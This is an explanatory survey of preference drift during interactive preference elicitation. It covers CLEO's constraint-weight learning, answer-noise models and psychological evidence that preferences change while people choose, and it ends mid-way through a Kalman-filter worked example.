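# Preference drift during interactive elicitation: how systems model constraint weights and requirements that change as a person answers

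## Learning what a person wants from comparisons

Preference elicitation is the task of learning what a person wants by asking questions and proposing options. The person is the *user* (many papers write "decision maker"), who might be picking a flight, configuring a computer or looking for a place to live. There can be thousands or millions of options, so a program has to search them, and to search well it needs a rule that scores an option roughly as the user would. It gets that rule through preference elicitation. Researchers also use preference elicitation for public decisions. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked each participant about 40 questions to learn how people weigh survival after a heart transplant against deaths on the waiting list, geography and equity. They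 then optimised an allocation policy for the preferences they had learned.

Users' preferences often change while they are answering questions, but most methods in this field assume that they stay fixed. After seeing the available options, a user may care less about a wish that seemed essential, or find that a simple requirement has a second part. Campigotto (2010), in *A Reactive Search Optimization approach to interactive decision making*, called this tendency *preference drift*. Drift is a problem for a learning system because nearly all of its information about the user comes from earlier answers, some of which are no longer true.

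### Proposing, comparing, relearning

An elicitation system proposes two options and asks the user which one they prefer. This question is called a *pairwise comparison*. The system then re-estimates its scoring rule from the answers so far and uses the new estimate to choose the next two options. This repeats until the user accepts a proposal or runs out of patience.

Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015), in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains*, explain why asking users to write down the whole rule at the start fails, even though it would be quicker. Users usually cannot define their preferences before seeing any tentative results, a complete specification takes more time and effort than they can spare, and turning a felt preference into a formula is hard. The paper cites March (1978), who argued in *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering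 of Choice* that a rational choice involves guessing both its uncertain consequences and the chooser's own future preferences. A house hunter who lists every requirement on the first day is therefore guessing at their later tastes. Pu and Chen (2008), in *User-Involved Preference Elicitation for Product Search and Recommender Systems*, give the example of air travellers, who do not think to mention the intermediate airport until an itinerary has them changing planes somewhere they dislike.

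*Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2006) describes a website where students searched about 200 real housing offers, each described by ten attributes. Logs of 63 active users show that they began by stating a little over two preferences on average. Those who saw only the six best matches to their stated preferences ended with an average of 3.04. Others saw three best matches plus three "suggestions", flats that would become the best choice if the user turned out to have some preference not yet stated, and they ended with an average of 3.69. In a supervised study with 40 students, those who started without suggestions found the flat they liked best 45% of the time, compared with 72% for those who started with suggestions. The students judged this themselves after going through the entire list. The preference counts don't show whether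 an added preference was new or one the student had held all along but hadn't thought to state.

Designers of systems built on language models now also assume that users begin without fully formed intents. In its user study with 75 participants, *DiscoverLLM* (2026) therefore assigned writing tasks with no extra priming.

Comparisons suit such users because they take little effort to answer. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) measured how long people took over different kinds of question. If a pairwise comparison counts as 1 unit of effort, setting numerical bounds with sliders counts as about 3 and ranking a full set of options as about 4. But one comparison carries very little information, so a system needs many of them, and a longer session gives the user more time to reconsider.

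### Constraints, weights and the score of a house

A *hard constraint* is a condition that every acceptable option must meet. An option may violate a *soft constraint*, but meeting it adds the constraint's *weight* to the option's score. In the housing example of Campigotto and colleagues, a budget of 300,000 euros is a hard constraint, and the wish for a garden if there is no park nearby is a soft one, written logically as "no park nearby implies garden". As this example shows, a soft constraint can combine several attributes. It can also include arithmetic, such as a distance below some threshold.

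The *utility function* is the rule that scores an option. Here it is the sum of the weights of the soft constraints that the option satisfies:

$$f(A) = w \cdot \psi(A)$$

The vector $\psi(A)$ has one entry for each soft constraint, 1 if option $A$ satisfies it and 0 if not, and $w$ lists the weights in the same order.

A house hunter might have two soft constraints. "Garden AND quiet street", written $x_1 \wedge x_2$, has weight 10, and "near the metro", written $x_3$, has weight 6. House A has the garden and the quiet street but no metro, so $\psi(A) = (1, 0)$ and its score is 10. House B has only the metro, so $\psi(B) = (0, 1)$ and its score is 6, and the house hunter prefers A.

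A house with a garden on a busy road and no metro nearby scores 0. Constraints are written as formulas because separate weights for each attribute can't represent this person's preferences. A garden alone is worth nothing to them, and neither is a quiet street alone, so both weights would have to be 0. The two together would then add 0 to the score, when they should add 10. Putting the "AND" inside the constraint solves this and keeps the score a plain weighted sum.

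Weighted sums are a simplification, but researchers keep using them for practical reasons. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) notes that one can learn non-linear functions, but the programs that search for the best option often cannot handle them. Zilberstein and colleagues proved that if one assumes only that more of each objective is never worse, finding the best outcome for two people can take communication that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. When they tested the simplification on their participants, large language model predictors given people's answers and written explanations were no more accurate than the fitted weighted sums.

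### How CLEO works

Campigotto and colleagues built the CLEO algorithm on this representation. Its inputs are a catalogue of attributes (garden, garage, crime rate, distance from work and so on), a set of basic conditions on those attributes, and the hard constraints. It combines the basic conditions itself to form candidate soft constraints, such as "garden AND quiet street". In the experiments, the candidates were all conjunctions of up to three conditions. The housing task had 40 conditions, which gives 40 singles, 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, or 10,700 candidates in total, almost all of them irrelevant to any given user.

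The first answers come from three random options, which the user ranks. CLEO then looks for weights that reproduce the answers, by solving

$$\min_{w,\ \xi \ge 0}\ \|w\|_1 + C \sum \xi_{ij}^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot (\psi(A^i) - \psi(A^j)) \ge 1 - \xi_{ij}$$

with one inequality for every answer in which the user preferred $A^i$ to $A^j$. The inequality requires the preferred option to outscore the other by at least 1. The *slack variable* $\xi_{ij}$ is the amount by which the weights fall short of this for that particular answer, and the objective penalises its square. So the learner can fail to fit an answer, at a price. The term $\|w\|_1$, the 1-norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Penalising it drives most weights to exactly zero, which leaves a short list of constraints, and the authors justify this by the psychological finding that people can only juggle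 a handful of factors at once. The number $C$ sets how much a misfit costs relative to a longer list. It starts at 1, and in later rounds CLEO tunes it by cross-validation, that is, by testing on answers held out from the fitting.

For the two houses, the inequality becomes $w_{12} - w_3 \ge 1 - \xi$, where $w_{12}$ is the weight of the garden-and-quiet pair and $w_3$ is the weight of the metro. The true weights, 10 and 6, satisfy it with no slack because their difference is 4. But one answer is not enough to identify them. A preference for the garden alone would explain the choice of House A equally well, and so would a preference for the quiet street alone. To distinguish these explanations, CLEO needs a comparison that involves, say, a garden on a busy road. Even with more comparisons, it can't recover the exact values 10 and 6, because doubling every weight leaves every noise-free choice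 the same.

The learned weights then go to a *Max-SMT* (maximum satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which finds the option with the greatest total weight of satisfied logical and arithmetic constraints. One part of the solver searches for a combination of true and false conditions that satisfies the logic. Another part checks whether any numbers fit that combination. For example, no distance can be both under 2 km and over 3 km. If no numbers fit, the solver records the conflict and tries again. To find the greatest total weight, it keeps raising the total that the next solution must reach.

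CLEO first runs the solver to find the best house under the current weights, and recommends it. If the user is not satisfied, CLEO runs the solver again with a temporary hard constraint that the new house must satisfy at least one soft constraint the first house violated. Suppose CLEO has learned the right weights and no house within budget has the garden, the quiet street and the metro. The first run returns House A, which is not near the metro, so the second run has to return a house that is, and it returns House B. The user compares the two, CLEO adds the answer to its data, and the learning step starts over.

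Attributes that appear in no current constraint get random values in both proposals, which helps when users have not said everything they want. This does no harm if the attributes are irrelevant to the user, but if one does matter, the user's choices will start to depend on it, and the system can learn this in the next round.

The solver is guaranteed to find the best option under the learned weights, but agreement between those weights and the user's is guaranteed only in the limit of enough data.

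### Mistaken answers

People also give wrong answers. They lose concentration, they get tired, or the two options are so close that the choice is nearly arbitrary. *Answer noise* is random error of this kind, in which the underlying preference stays the same. CLEO's authors simulate it with the probit model, which goes back to the psychology of individual choice. Each time the user looks at an option, its true utility $f$ picks up a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and the user chooses whichever option seems better at that moment. The probability of choosing $A^i$ over $A^j$ is then

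$$P(A^i \succ A^j) = \Phi\left(\frac{f(A^i) - f(A^j)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The authors set the variance to 10. For Houses A and B the utility gap is 4, the fraction is about 0.89, and the house hunter picks A 81% of the time. About one answer in five goes to B, although nothing about the person's preferences has changed.

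This variance was chosen to make the errors comparable in size with the utilities, but in the housing experiment it doesn't seem to have done so. The simulated users' weights were drawn at random between 1 and 100, and when two options differ by 20 points, the formula gives a wrong answer less than once in 100,000 comparisons. Noise of this size therefore matters only for near ties, so CLEO's good results under it are weaker evidence of robustness than they might seem.

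### What the housing experiment found

In the main test, simulated users looked for a place to build a house. Fifteen attributes described each location, ten hard constraints determined which combinations were possible, and the price depended on the other attributes. The test used 400 random utility functions at each of three levels of difficulty. Every simulated user had fixed preferences and gave noisy answers. On average, CLEO needed 22 comparisons to reach the user's preferred house with three soft constraints and 69 with nine. Nine is unrealistic for a human being, according to the paper, but was included to test how the method scales.

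CLEO's results varied widely between runs. Its loss is the utility a user gives up by taking its recommendation instead of the best possible house. In the three-constraint case, the interquartile range of this loss (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of runs) was 70.8% at the point where CLEO converges. The published curves plot medians. If the median loss is zero at that point, the 25th percentile must also be zero, so the worst quarter of runs lost at least 70.8% of the achievable utility. After 40 comparisons, the range was still 45.4%. The researchers traced the problem to runs in which early answers had led CLEO to poor weights, and the comparisons it generated from those weights were not informative enough to correct them. This happened with users who never changed their minds. A user who does change puts the learner in much the same position, because its weights are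 then wrong and also determine which comparisons come next.

CLEO did far better than an established Bayesian method, published by Guo and Sanner in 2010, on problems with only yes-or-no attributes. With ten attributes, CLEO needed 25 comparisons to find the preferred option, while the Bayesian method still had a utility loss of more than 10% after 50. Part of the gap comes from the choice of test, because the simulated users valued conjunctions. The Bayesian method gives each attribute value a separate weight, so it could not properly represent "garden AND quiet street" however many answers it received. The result is therefore good evidence for learning formulas, but weaker evidence about which way of handling uncertainty is better.

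### Why a changed mind looks like a mistake

CLEO adds one comparison to its data each round, and the next round refits the weights to all the comparisons so far. The same $C$ multiplies every squared slack, and the optimization problem does not include when the user gave each answer.

A small calculation shows what follows. Suppose that the house hunter has chosen A over B in $n$ early comparisons, has since come to care more about the metro than about the garden and the quiet street, and now chooses B over A in $m$ later ones. Write $g$ for the learned gap $w_{12} - w_3$. The old answers call for $g \ge 1$ and the new ones for $g \le -1$. No value satisfies both, so slack has to absorb the conflict. If $C$ is large enough for the 1-norm not to matter, CLEO minimises

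$$n(1 - g)^2 + m(1 + g)^2, \quad \text{which gives} \quad g = \frac{n - m}{n + m}.$$

With five old answers and one new one, $g$ is 0.67 and CLEO still recommends House A. After five new answers the houses tie, and a sixth puts House B ahead. Six comparisons is more than a quarter of the 22 that the whole search took on average with three soft constraints. CLEO would seldom repeat the same pair, but old and new answers to any comparisons that depend on these two constraints would conflict in the same way. The result depends only on how many answers favor each house, so changing their order would not affect it.

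This is the right behaviour for a user who occasionally slips. Someone who still values the houses at 10 and 6 will pick B in about one comparison in five, and a learner that reversed its ranking after one such answer would never settle. But an isolated reversal looks the same whether the user has slipped or changed their preferences, and CLEO always treats it as a slip.

Later methods have changed much of the approach but not this part. In *Constructive Preference Elicitation by Setwise Max-margin Learning*, Teso, Passerini and Viappiani (2016) learn several candidate weight vectors at once to get more varied proposals, but they too collect all answers in one set and use slack variables to absorb inconsistencies. In *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning*, Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025) replace the slack variables with the Bradley-Terry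 model, which is similar to probit but uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one. On a computer-configuration task, their method chose questions from a precomputed pool and came within 10% of the best achievable utility after about 50 comparisons. It retrains on all answers so far in every round, and the 20 simulated users had fixed weights.

The newest work makes this assumption just as firmly. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) posits a "unique true utility function" and error-free answers. Polyhedral methods discard the weights that contradict each answer, and Defresne and colleagues point out that inconsistent answers can leave no weights. The heart-transplant study did question real people, whose preferences may well have shifted during 40 questions about life and death. Zilberstein and colleagues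 allow for a margin of error in each answer but still model each person with a single true weight vector.

In a 2010 thesis, Campigotto had already criticized the simulated users on which researchers test interactive methods, because their utility is too simple, they make no errors, and their preferences stay fixed. People may add objectives or change how objectives relate once they see what is possible, and a system cannot count on them to report the change because they may not notice it. Campigotto also adapted BC-EMO, a genetic algorithm, to give less weight to outdated answers. Five years later, CLEO's simulated users had complex utilities and made errors, but their preferences still stayed fixed.

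It is harder to say how often real users' preferences drift. Pu and Chen report that in their earlier studies every user changed at least one initial preference during a search, many because hardly any product met all their initial wishes. Someone who gives up on a garden because no affordable house has one may still want a garden just as much, so a change in what a user asks for doesn't prove that the user's preferences have changed.

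Campigotto and colleagues left drift to later work but briefly proposed how to represent it. The weights of the soft constraints could change over time, and the logical formulas could gradually change too, so that $x_1 \wedge x_2$ becomes $x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_4$ when the user realises that the requirement is more complex. For the house hunter, the metro's weight might rise from 6 to above 10, or the garden and the quiet street might no longer be enough without a further feature $x_4$. CLEO's candidates already include conjunctions of three conditions, so the representation can express both kinds of change. The paper gives no procedure for detecting either kind, or for deciding what to do with earlier answers.

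## Why people's preferences change while they are being asked

Suppose the house hunter chose House A, with the garden and the quiet street, over House B, near the metro. Ten questions later, they pick a house like B over a house like A. There are at least four possible reasons, each with different implications for the earlier answer.

The new answer may be a *slip*, an error caused by tiredness or a near tie, with the preference unchanged. It may also be a *disclosure* of a requirement the person already had but was never asked about. For example, the second garden house may have been at the top of a steep hill, and the house hunter may have always had bad knees. Both answers are true, and they contradict each other only in a model that has no constraint for hills.

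The preference may also have changed just for this decision. As the house hunter starts to lean toward B, the metro seems more important and the garden seems less appealing because of all the mowing, but a week later both matter as much as they did before. Or the change may last, as when the house hunter decides to give up the car and a year later still wants to live near a station.

Only the temporary and lasting changes are preference drift. A lasting change makes the earlier answer *stale*, meaning it no longer reflects what the person prefers. A temporary change is harder to handle because the earlier answer is wrong today but may be right again by the time the person moves in.

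An answer can also change because the user's beliefs about the options have changed. *Job Ads as Signals* (Adrjan, Balgová and colleagues, 2026) offered German workers hypothetical jobs, some with a monthly public transport pass. Many workers valued the pass at more than twice its market price, apparently because they took it as a sign of other good things about the job. Similarly, a house hunter may begin to take "near the metro" to mean "noisy". The weight they place on the metro would then seem to fall, even though they like it as much as before.

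Asking the user which of these has happened may not help much. In *Positive Illusions*, Wells and Iyengar (2005) followed graduating students through year-long job searches and found that the students thought their preferences were more consistent than they really were.

### Constructed and discovered preferences

Many psychologists hold that people *construct* their preferences. On this view, people often have no ready-made ranking, so they work one out while deciding, and the options they see influence the result. Some economists hold instead that people *discover* their preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, describe this as the view that people have true tastes but learn them, incompletely, through experience.

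The two views lead to different predictions. If people are discovering what they want, their answers should become more consistent with practice. What they learn should last more than a week and should not depend on which house is in the lead. If they are constructing what they want, the weights they give to attributes should shift to favor whichever option is in the lead. The weights on unrelated attributes should shift together, and a later decision could reverse all of these shifts.

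Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change Through Choice*, discuss "self-herding", in which people look at their own past choices, infer what they like, and act on that inference. An arbitrary first choice can then lead to a long run of consistent ones. A house hunter who keeps choosing gardens may have discovered a love of gardens or may just be following their own first answer, and the consistency alone doesn't show which. CLEO's first three options are random, so that first answer could depend heavily on chance.

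### Ratings that move toward the choice

*Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak, 2004) is the most direct test of whether people construct their preferences for weighted attributes. In its first experiment, 80 undergraduates imagined that they were waiting for job offers. They rated the desirability of various features from −5 to +5, and the weight they would give to the commute, office, vacation and salary from 0 to 8.

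After a short unrelated task, the students received two job offers. Splendor, a department store chain, offered an 18-minute commute and a private office, but little vacation and a salary $600 below the industry average of $40,000. Its competitor, Bonnie's Best, paid $800 above the average and gave more vacation, but the commute took 40 minutes and the office was a cubicle. To make one offer more attractive, the researchers told a random half of the students that Splendor was in a fun part of town and Bonnie's Best in a dull industrial one, and told the other half the reverse. The students then chose an offer and rated all the features again.

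When Splendor had the good location, 92% of the students chose it, and when Bonnie's Best had it, 72% chose Bonnie's Best. The students also changed their ratings of the other features, so that Splendor's now appealed more to those who had chosen Splendor and less to those who had chosen Bonnie's Best. The weights the two groups gave to the commute, the office and the vacation diverged in the same way, but the weights they gave to the salary did not. The paper calls this a *coherence shift*.

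The researchers multiplied each feature's desirability by its weight, which gives a measure close to a learning system's utility function. On this measure, the job a student chose explains about 26% of the variation in how much the ratings changed (partial η² = 0.26). The paper reports no standardised effect sizes, so this figure is calculated from its test statistics.

The second experiment, with another 80 students, tested whether the shift comes before the decision. According to the older theory of cognitive dissonance, people adjust their preferences only after committing to a choice, to feel better about what they gave up. This time the two jobs did not differ in location. The researchers told the students to hold off deciding because another company might buy one of the two firms and cancel its new jobs. The students rated everything while they waited, learned that the purchase was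 off, made their choice and rated everything again. The researchers excluded four students whose final choice differed from their first leaning.

The combined score runs from −1 (entirely in favor of Bonnie's Best) to 1 (entirely in favor of Splendor). Students who chose Bonnie's Best went from −0.11 at the start to −0.23 while waiting and −0.27 after choosing, so about three quarters of their shift came before they chose. Those who chose Splendor went from 0.07 to 0.08 to 0.11, and only the final score differed reliably from the start, so the evidence for a shift during the decision comes from only one group. The overall effect was also smaller (a partial η² of about 0.16), and the commute was the only attribute whose weight shifted reliably. The gap between the groups still roughly doubled, from 0.18 to 0.38.

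The paper explains this by influence in both directions. A person's view of the attributes affects which option is ahead, and the leading option affects how they view the attributes, until one option seems clearly better. The paper calls this process constraint satisfaction, but these "constraints" are links between judgments in a person's mind, not conditions on a house. For the house hunter, a slight lead for House A would make the garden seem more valuable, which would increase the lead.

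A coherence shift on its own would not make the house hunter switch from A to B. The students mostly chose the job their first ratings already favored, and the researchers found no evidence that their preferences had reversed. Contradictions can arise when something new tips the next decision the other way, as the location did in the first experiment. The weights then shift to support the new favorite, and if the shift persists, it also affects later answers.

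### How long the shift lasts

The same group tested whether these shifts last. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2007), Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues gave the job choice to 28 students and repeated the ratings a week later. On the ten-point desirability scale, the average lean toward the chosen job rose from 0.41 before the choice to 0.95 just after it. A week later it was 0.10, which did not differ reliably from the level before the choice.

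The weights recovered less completely. Before the choice, the attributes on which the chosen job was better and those on which it was worse both had an average weight of 5.7 out of 8. Just after the choice, the averages were 5.9 and 4.57, and a week later they were 5.16 and 4.75. The gap between them, which is what matters for a choice, rose from 0 to 1.33 and then fell to 0.41. About 30% of the shift in relative weight therefore remained after a week, although with 28 people this figure is very uncertain.

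A second experiment, with 82 students, added another pair of jobs and repeated the ratings only ten minutes after the second choice. In three of the four groups of choosers, desirability ratings had returned to about where they started. The exception was the group that chose Bonnie's Best, which contained 63% of the students. The researchers have no clear explanation, but suggest that accepting a long commute and a cubicle for the sake of money may have taken more conscious thought.

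Simon and Spiller (2016), in *The Elasticity of Preferences*, had people make the same choice twice, six to eight weeks apart. By the second session, people's attribute preferences had returned to near their original levels, and they then shifted again to support whichever option the person chose. This is hard to explain as people discovering preferences they already had, because someone who learned during the first choice how much a short commute matters to them should still have known it at the second.

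A shift in preference can also start to fade within minutes. Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, had 178 people rate snacks from 1 to 100, choose between 50 pairs, and rate the snacks again. Two of the three groups also rated both snacks while choosing. During the choice, the ratings of the chosen and the rejected snack moved apart by 4.0 points on average in one group and 6.5 in the other. Only about 2 points of that shift remained in the final ratings.

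Simon and colleagues expect some shifts to last. They think this is more likely when the attributes are new to the person, as for a first-time parent comparing strollers, or when the person keeps going back over the decision. Looking for a house often involves both. The students in their study also had nothing at stake, because the jobs were imaginary.

### Does choosing change preferences or reveal them?

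Most research on this question has used a procedure introduced by Brehm in 1956, in which people rate some items, choose between pairs of them and rate them again. Ratings of the chosen items usually rise, and ratings of the rejected ones fall. Chen and Risen (2010), in *Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that this can happen even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a house hunter's real liking for two houses is 62 and 58 out of 100, but imprecise first ratings put both at 60. The house hunter chooses the house they really like more, and later rates the two houses 62 and 58. The ratings have moved four points apart only because the second ones are more accurate. This is a selection effect, because the researcher sorts the ratings by a choice that reflects the existing preference. Simulations by Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-induced preference change in the free-choice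 paradigm*, confirmed that imprecise ratings alone can produce the usual pattern.

Selection had less room to affect the first job experiment, because a randomly assigned location largely determined the choice. In the second, the students sorted themselves into groups that already differed at the start, so selection may explain part of the shift, but it can't easily explain why the ratings then went back. If the ratings after the choice were simply a more accurate measure of a stable preference, the ratings ten minutes or a week later should have agreed with them. The authors acknowledge another weakness. Only the questions right after the choice named the employer, so some students may have rated the cubicle together with the salary that came with it.

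Later studies avoided the selection problem and still found a change. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, had people choose blindly between holiday destinations, so that their existing preferences could not guide the choice, and their ratings still shifted. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that corrected for selection, with 2,191 participants in total. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no sign of publication bias. Some of these changes may last for years. According to PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make*, three years later people in one experiment still rated the destinations they had chosen higher, but only if they had made the choice themselves.

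Alós-Ferrer and Granic were not convinced that these findings matter for real decisions, because the psychological studies mostly measured ratings instead of later choices, used hypothetical options, and often deceived participants. Their own preregistered experiment paid people according to their choices between lotteries. One lottery paid £4.70 with a 32% chance and £1.50 otherwise. Some participants first saw it beside a plainly worse lottery, such as one with the same payouts but only a 27% chance of the larger prize, so they chose it. Others saw it beside a plainly better one and rejected it. All of them then chose between this lottery and a new one that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse. If choosing an option makes people like it more, those who had chosen the lottery earlier should have picked it more often.

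People who had chosen the eight lotteries earlier did not pick them noticeably more often than people who had rejected them, averaging 6.05 and 6.02 picks out of 8. A separate group that had not seen the lotteries before averaged 6.06. The main analysis covered 586 people, after the researchers excluded 132 who had chosen a plainly worse lottery at least once. Including those people did not change the result. The researchers had planned for 650 participants to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a very small effect, but probably not one of 0.40.

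This result is compatible with the coherence shifts. When one lottery is plainly better, people don't have to deliberate, so there is no conflict for a shift in weights to resolve. The experiment is good evidence against self-herding in choices of this kind, because having picked an option did not by itself make people pick it again. But it did not test choices with trade-offs, as its authors acknowledge, so it doesn't show what happens when someone deliberates over a hard comparison. Elicitation questions almost always involve trade-offs. In CLEO, for example, the second house has to satisfy a constraint that the first one violates, and it is usually worse in some other way.

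Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024), in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, reanalysed data from 30 people who each made 210 choices between snacks to eat at the end of the session. When the same pair came up twice, people were less likely to choose the same snack again if they had made more choices in between. Random slips would not produce this pattern, because they are equally likely however many choices come in between. The researchers then fitted a model in which each choice raises the value of the chosen snack and lowers that of the rejected one by the same amount. In the best fit, this amount averaged 18 cents per choice, on a scale from 0 to 3 dollars. The model fitted better with the choices in their true order than in reverse, which rules out fixed values.

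Zylberberg and colleagues think a person's state of mind, such as a craving for something salty, lasts longer than a single choice and so affects several in a row. They don't conclude that choosing causes the change. One of the other datasets they examined also showed no effect of order, possibly because its participants alternated between picking their most and least liked snacks.

### Learning and fatigue in long questionnaires

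Economists often estimate preferences with discrete choice experiments, in which people make a series of choices between described options. People may get better at choosing as they go along, or they may get tired. Either changes how they answer but need not change what they prefer. In the noise model from the previous section, the chance of picking House A depends on the utility gap multiplied by $\lambda = 1/(\sqrt{2}\,\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If fatigue doubles $\sigma$, the house hunter picks House A 67% of the time instead of 81%, even though the weights are still 10 and 6.

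The data depend only on the product of $\lambda$ and the weights. When learning makes answers less noisy, every weight therefore appears to grow by the same factor, and when fatigue makes them noisier, every weight appears to shrink in the same way. A uniform change in noise can't explain a change in one weight relative to the others, so statistical tests for drift check for relative changes.

Nguyen, Jokimäki and colleagues (2021), in *Valuing informal carers' quality of life using best-worst scaling*, found learning of this kind. They asked 1,005 people in Finland to pick the best and worst aspects of a carer's life in each of eight descriptions. Answers were more consistent in the last four tasks than in the first four, with $\lambda$ higher by a factor of 1.069. For the house hunter, the same increase would raise House A's share of choices from 81% to 83%. The effect did not appear when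 the researchers divided the eight tasks at other points. Their model could not have detected drift because it assumed the same weights in both halves.

In *Balancing the rota* (Dall'Ora, Barker and colleagues, 2026), nurses' aversion to losing whole weekends seemed to grow stronger as they answered, while their preferences about night work and pay stayed comparatively stable. The study gave 1,449 registered nurses in the UK twelve choices between two shift patterns, which differed in shift length, predictability, the ability to request shifts, weekends off, night work and pay. Allowing for each choice's position in the sequence improved the model's fit by a small but statistically clear amount.

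A uniform change in noise would have affected all three. Even so, the nurses' preferences may not have changed, because tired people sometimes simplify a task by considering only one attribute. According to the paper, the causes could include fatigue, strategic answering and a sharpening of preferences, but the study's design can't separate them. The evidence for change in particular attributes is also weak. A model that let the effects of individual attributes vary with task position fitted slightly worse than one with a single overall trend, after a penalty for its extra parameters. With more than 17,000 choices in the data, even very small effects can be statistically significant.

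### How much drift to expect in one session

In Lee and Holyoak's snack experiment, about 9% of choices contradicted people's first ratings but agreed with their final ones. Lee and Holyoak call these changes of mind. Another 6 to 7% contradicted both sets of ratings, which suggests a slip in the choice. About 6% agreed with the first ratings but not the final ones.

Only part of the 9% can count as drift. If preferences were stable and the two sets of ratings equally imprecise, the first ratings would conflict with a choice as often as the final ones, about 6% of the time. The remaining 3 or so choices in 100 are evidence of a real change, and they make up about a fifth of all the choices that contradicted the first ratings. Some of this change could be discovery, if people knew their own tastes better by the end. But the estimate misses any preference that changed for the choice and then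 changed back, because these cases look like slips.

At this rate, a CLEO session of 22 comparisons would contain less than one answer that reflects a changed preference, and one or two slips. Changed preferences could well affect more answers about houses. A shift of 2 to 6 points out of 100 can only reverse a choice between nearly equal options, and the snacks in a pair were often more than 20 points apart. CLEO proposes two houses that both score well under its current weights, so close comparisons may be more common. None of these experiments tested whether a requirement gains a new condition.

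Most of the measured drift fades within minutes or weeks, but the system has to collect an answer before then. A house hunter accepts a house when its advantages seem largest, and lives in it after that exaggeration has faded. Simon and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason people regret purchases. Weights learned from the last few answers before a decision may likewise overstate how much better the chosen house is than the rejected one.

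## Changes in how much each constraint matters

Suppose the weight of "garden AND quiet street" falls from 10 to 4 while the weight of the metro stays at 6. House A used to beat House B by 10 to 6, but now B beats A by 6 to 4. This is *weight drift*, in which the weights change but the constraints stay the same.

A model can represent weight drift by letting the weights depend on time, so that the score of house $A$ at question $t$ is $w(t) \cdot \psi(A)$. The model also needs an assumption about how the weights move between questions. If they could take any value at every question, each answer would provide information about the weights only at that question, and a single comparison can't determine even two weights.

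### Paths from the old weights to the new ones

The simplest assumption is a sudden jump at some question $\tau$:

$$w(t) = w_{\text{old}} \ \text{ for } t < \tau, \qquad w(t) = w_{\text{new}} \ \text{ for } t \ge \tau$$

A model in which the weights change once, at time $\tau$, suits a house hunter who visits a friend's garden, sees how much work it takes, and that afternoon stops caring about having one. It treats every answer before $\tau$ as evidence about the old weights and every later answer as evidence about the new ones.

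A linear passage spreads the change over a window of questions:

$$w(t) = (1 - \rho_t)\, w_{\text{old}} + \rho_t\, w_{\text{new}}$$

Here $\rho_t$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 during the window, which assumes that the person changes at a constant rate and then stops. If the fall from 10 to 4 takes ten questions, the weight drops by 0.6 with each question, and B overtakes A at the seventh.

People who are learning about the options may change quickly at first and then settle. With $k$ questions since the change began and a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, this gives

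$$w = w_{\text{new}} + (w_{\text{old}} - w_{\text{new}})\,\delta^k$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, the garden pair's weight goes from 10 to 7, 5.5 and 4.75, so B is ahead after two questions.

Liechty, Fong and DeSarbo (2005), in *Dynamic Models Incorporating Individual Heterogeneity*, found that models with changing weights did better than models with fixed weights on simulated data from conjoint analysis, a market research method that infers weights from people's ratings of described products. Each simulated person rated 27 products. In the "learning" scenario, weights approached their final values roughly exponentially. In the "rule simplification" scenario, weights suddenly dropped to zero, as if the person had decided to ignore an attribute, and small weights were the most likely to drop.

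These three paths are useful for simulating people, but a system that relied on one of them would have to work out when the change began and where it was heading. A *random walk* needs neither:

$$w(t) = w(t-1) + u(t), \qquad u(t) \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \varepsilon I)$$

Each weight changes by a small random amount between questions, with mean zero and variance $\varepsilon$, independently of the other weights. This assumes that preferences shift slightly all the time, in no particular direction. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a weight typically moves by about 3 over ten questions and has about a 3% chance of falling by 6 or more.

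### Following a random walk with comparisons

Sports statisticians have worked on this model for decades, because players' skills change and game results are pairwise comparisons. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (Szczecinski and Tihon, 2021) gives a general version that also covers teams, where a team's strength is the sum of its players' skills. A house can be treated as a team whose players are the soft constraints it satisfies. The weights are then the players' skills, and the vector $x = \psi(A) - \psi(B)$ records which constraints are on which side.

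The system keeps a best estimate $\mu$ of the weights and a covariance matrix $V$, which holds the variance of each estimate and how the errors in different estimates are related. Before each question, the random walk adds $\varepsilon$ to every variance:

$$\bar V = V + \varepsilon I$$

The answer then changes both the estimate and the uncertainty:

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \bar V x\, \frac{s g}{s^2 + h\omega}, \qquad V \leftarrow \bar V - \bar V x x^{\top} \bar V\, \frac{h}{s^2 + h\omega}, \qquad \omega = x^{\top} \bar V x$$

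Here $\omega$ is the variance of the estimated utility gap between the two houses, and $s$ sets the scale of the answer noise. The number $g$ is positive if the user chose A and negative if they chose B, and its magnitude is larger for more surprising answers. The number $h$ measures how much information the answer carries.

Suppose the current estimates are 10 for the garden pair and 6 for the metro, each with variance 4, and $\varepsilon = 1$. The answer noise is the same as in CLEO's experiments, so $s = \sqrt{20}$. Both houses also have a garage, a third soft constraint included to show what happens to a weight that the question does not test. The user now chooses B.

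| | After the last answer | Just before the new answer | After the user chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
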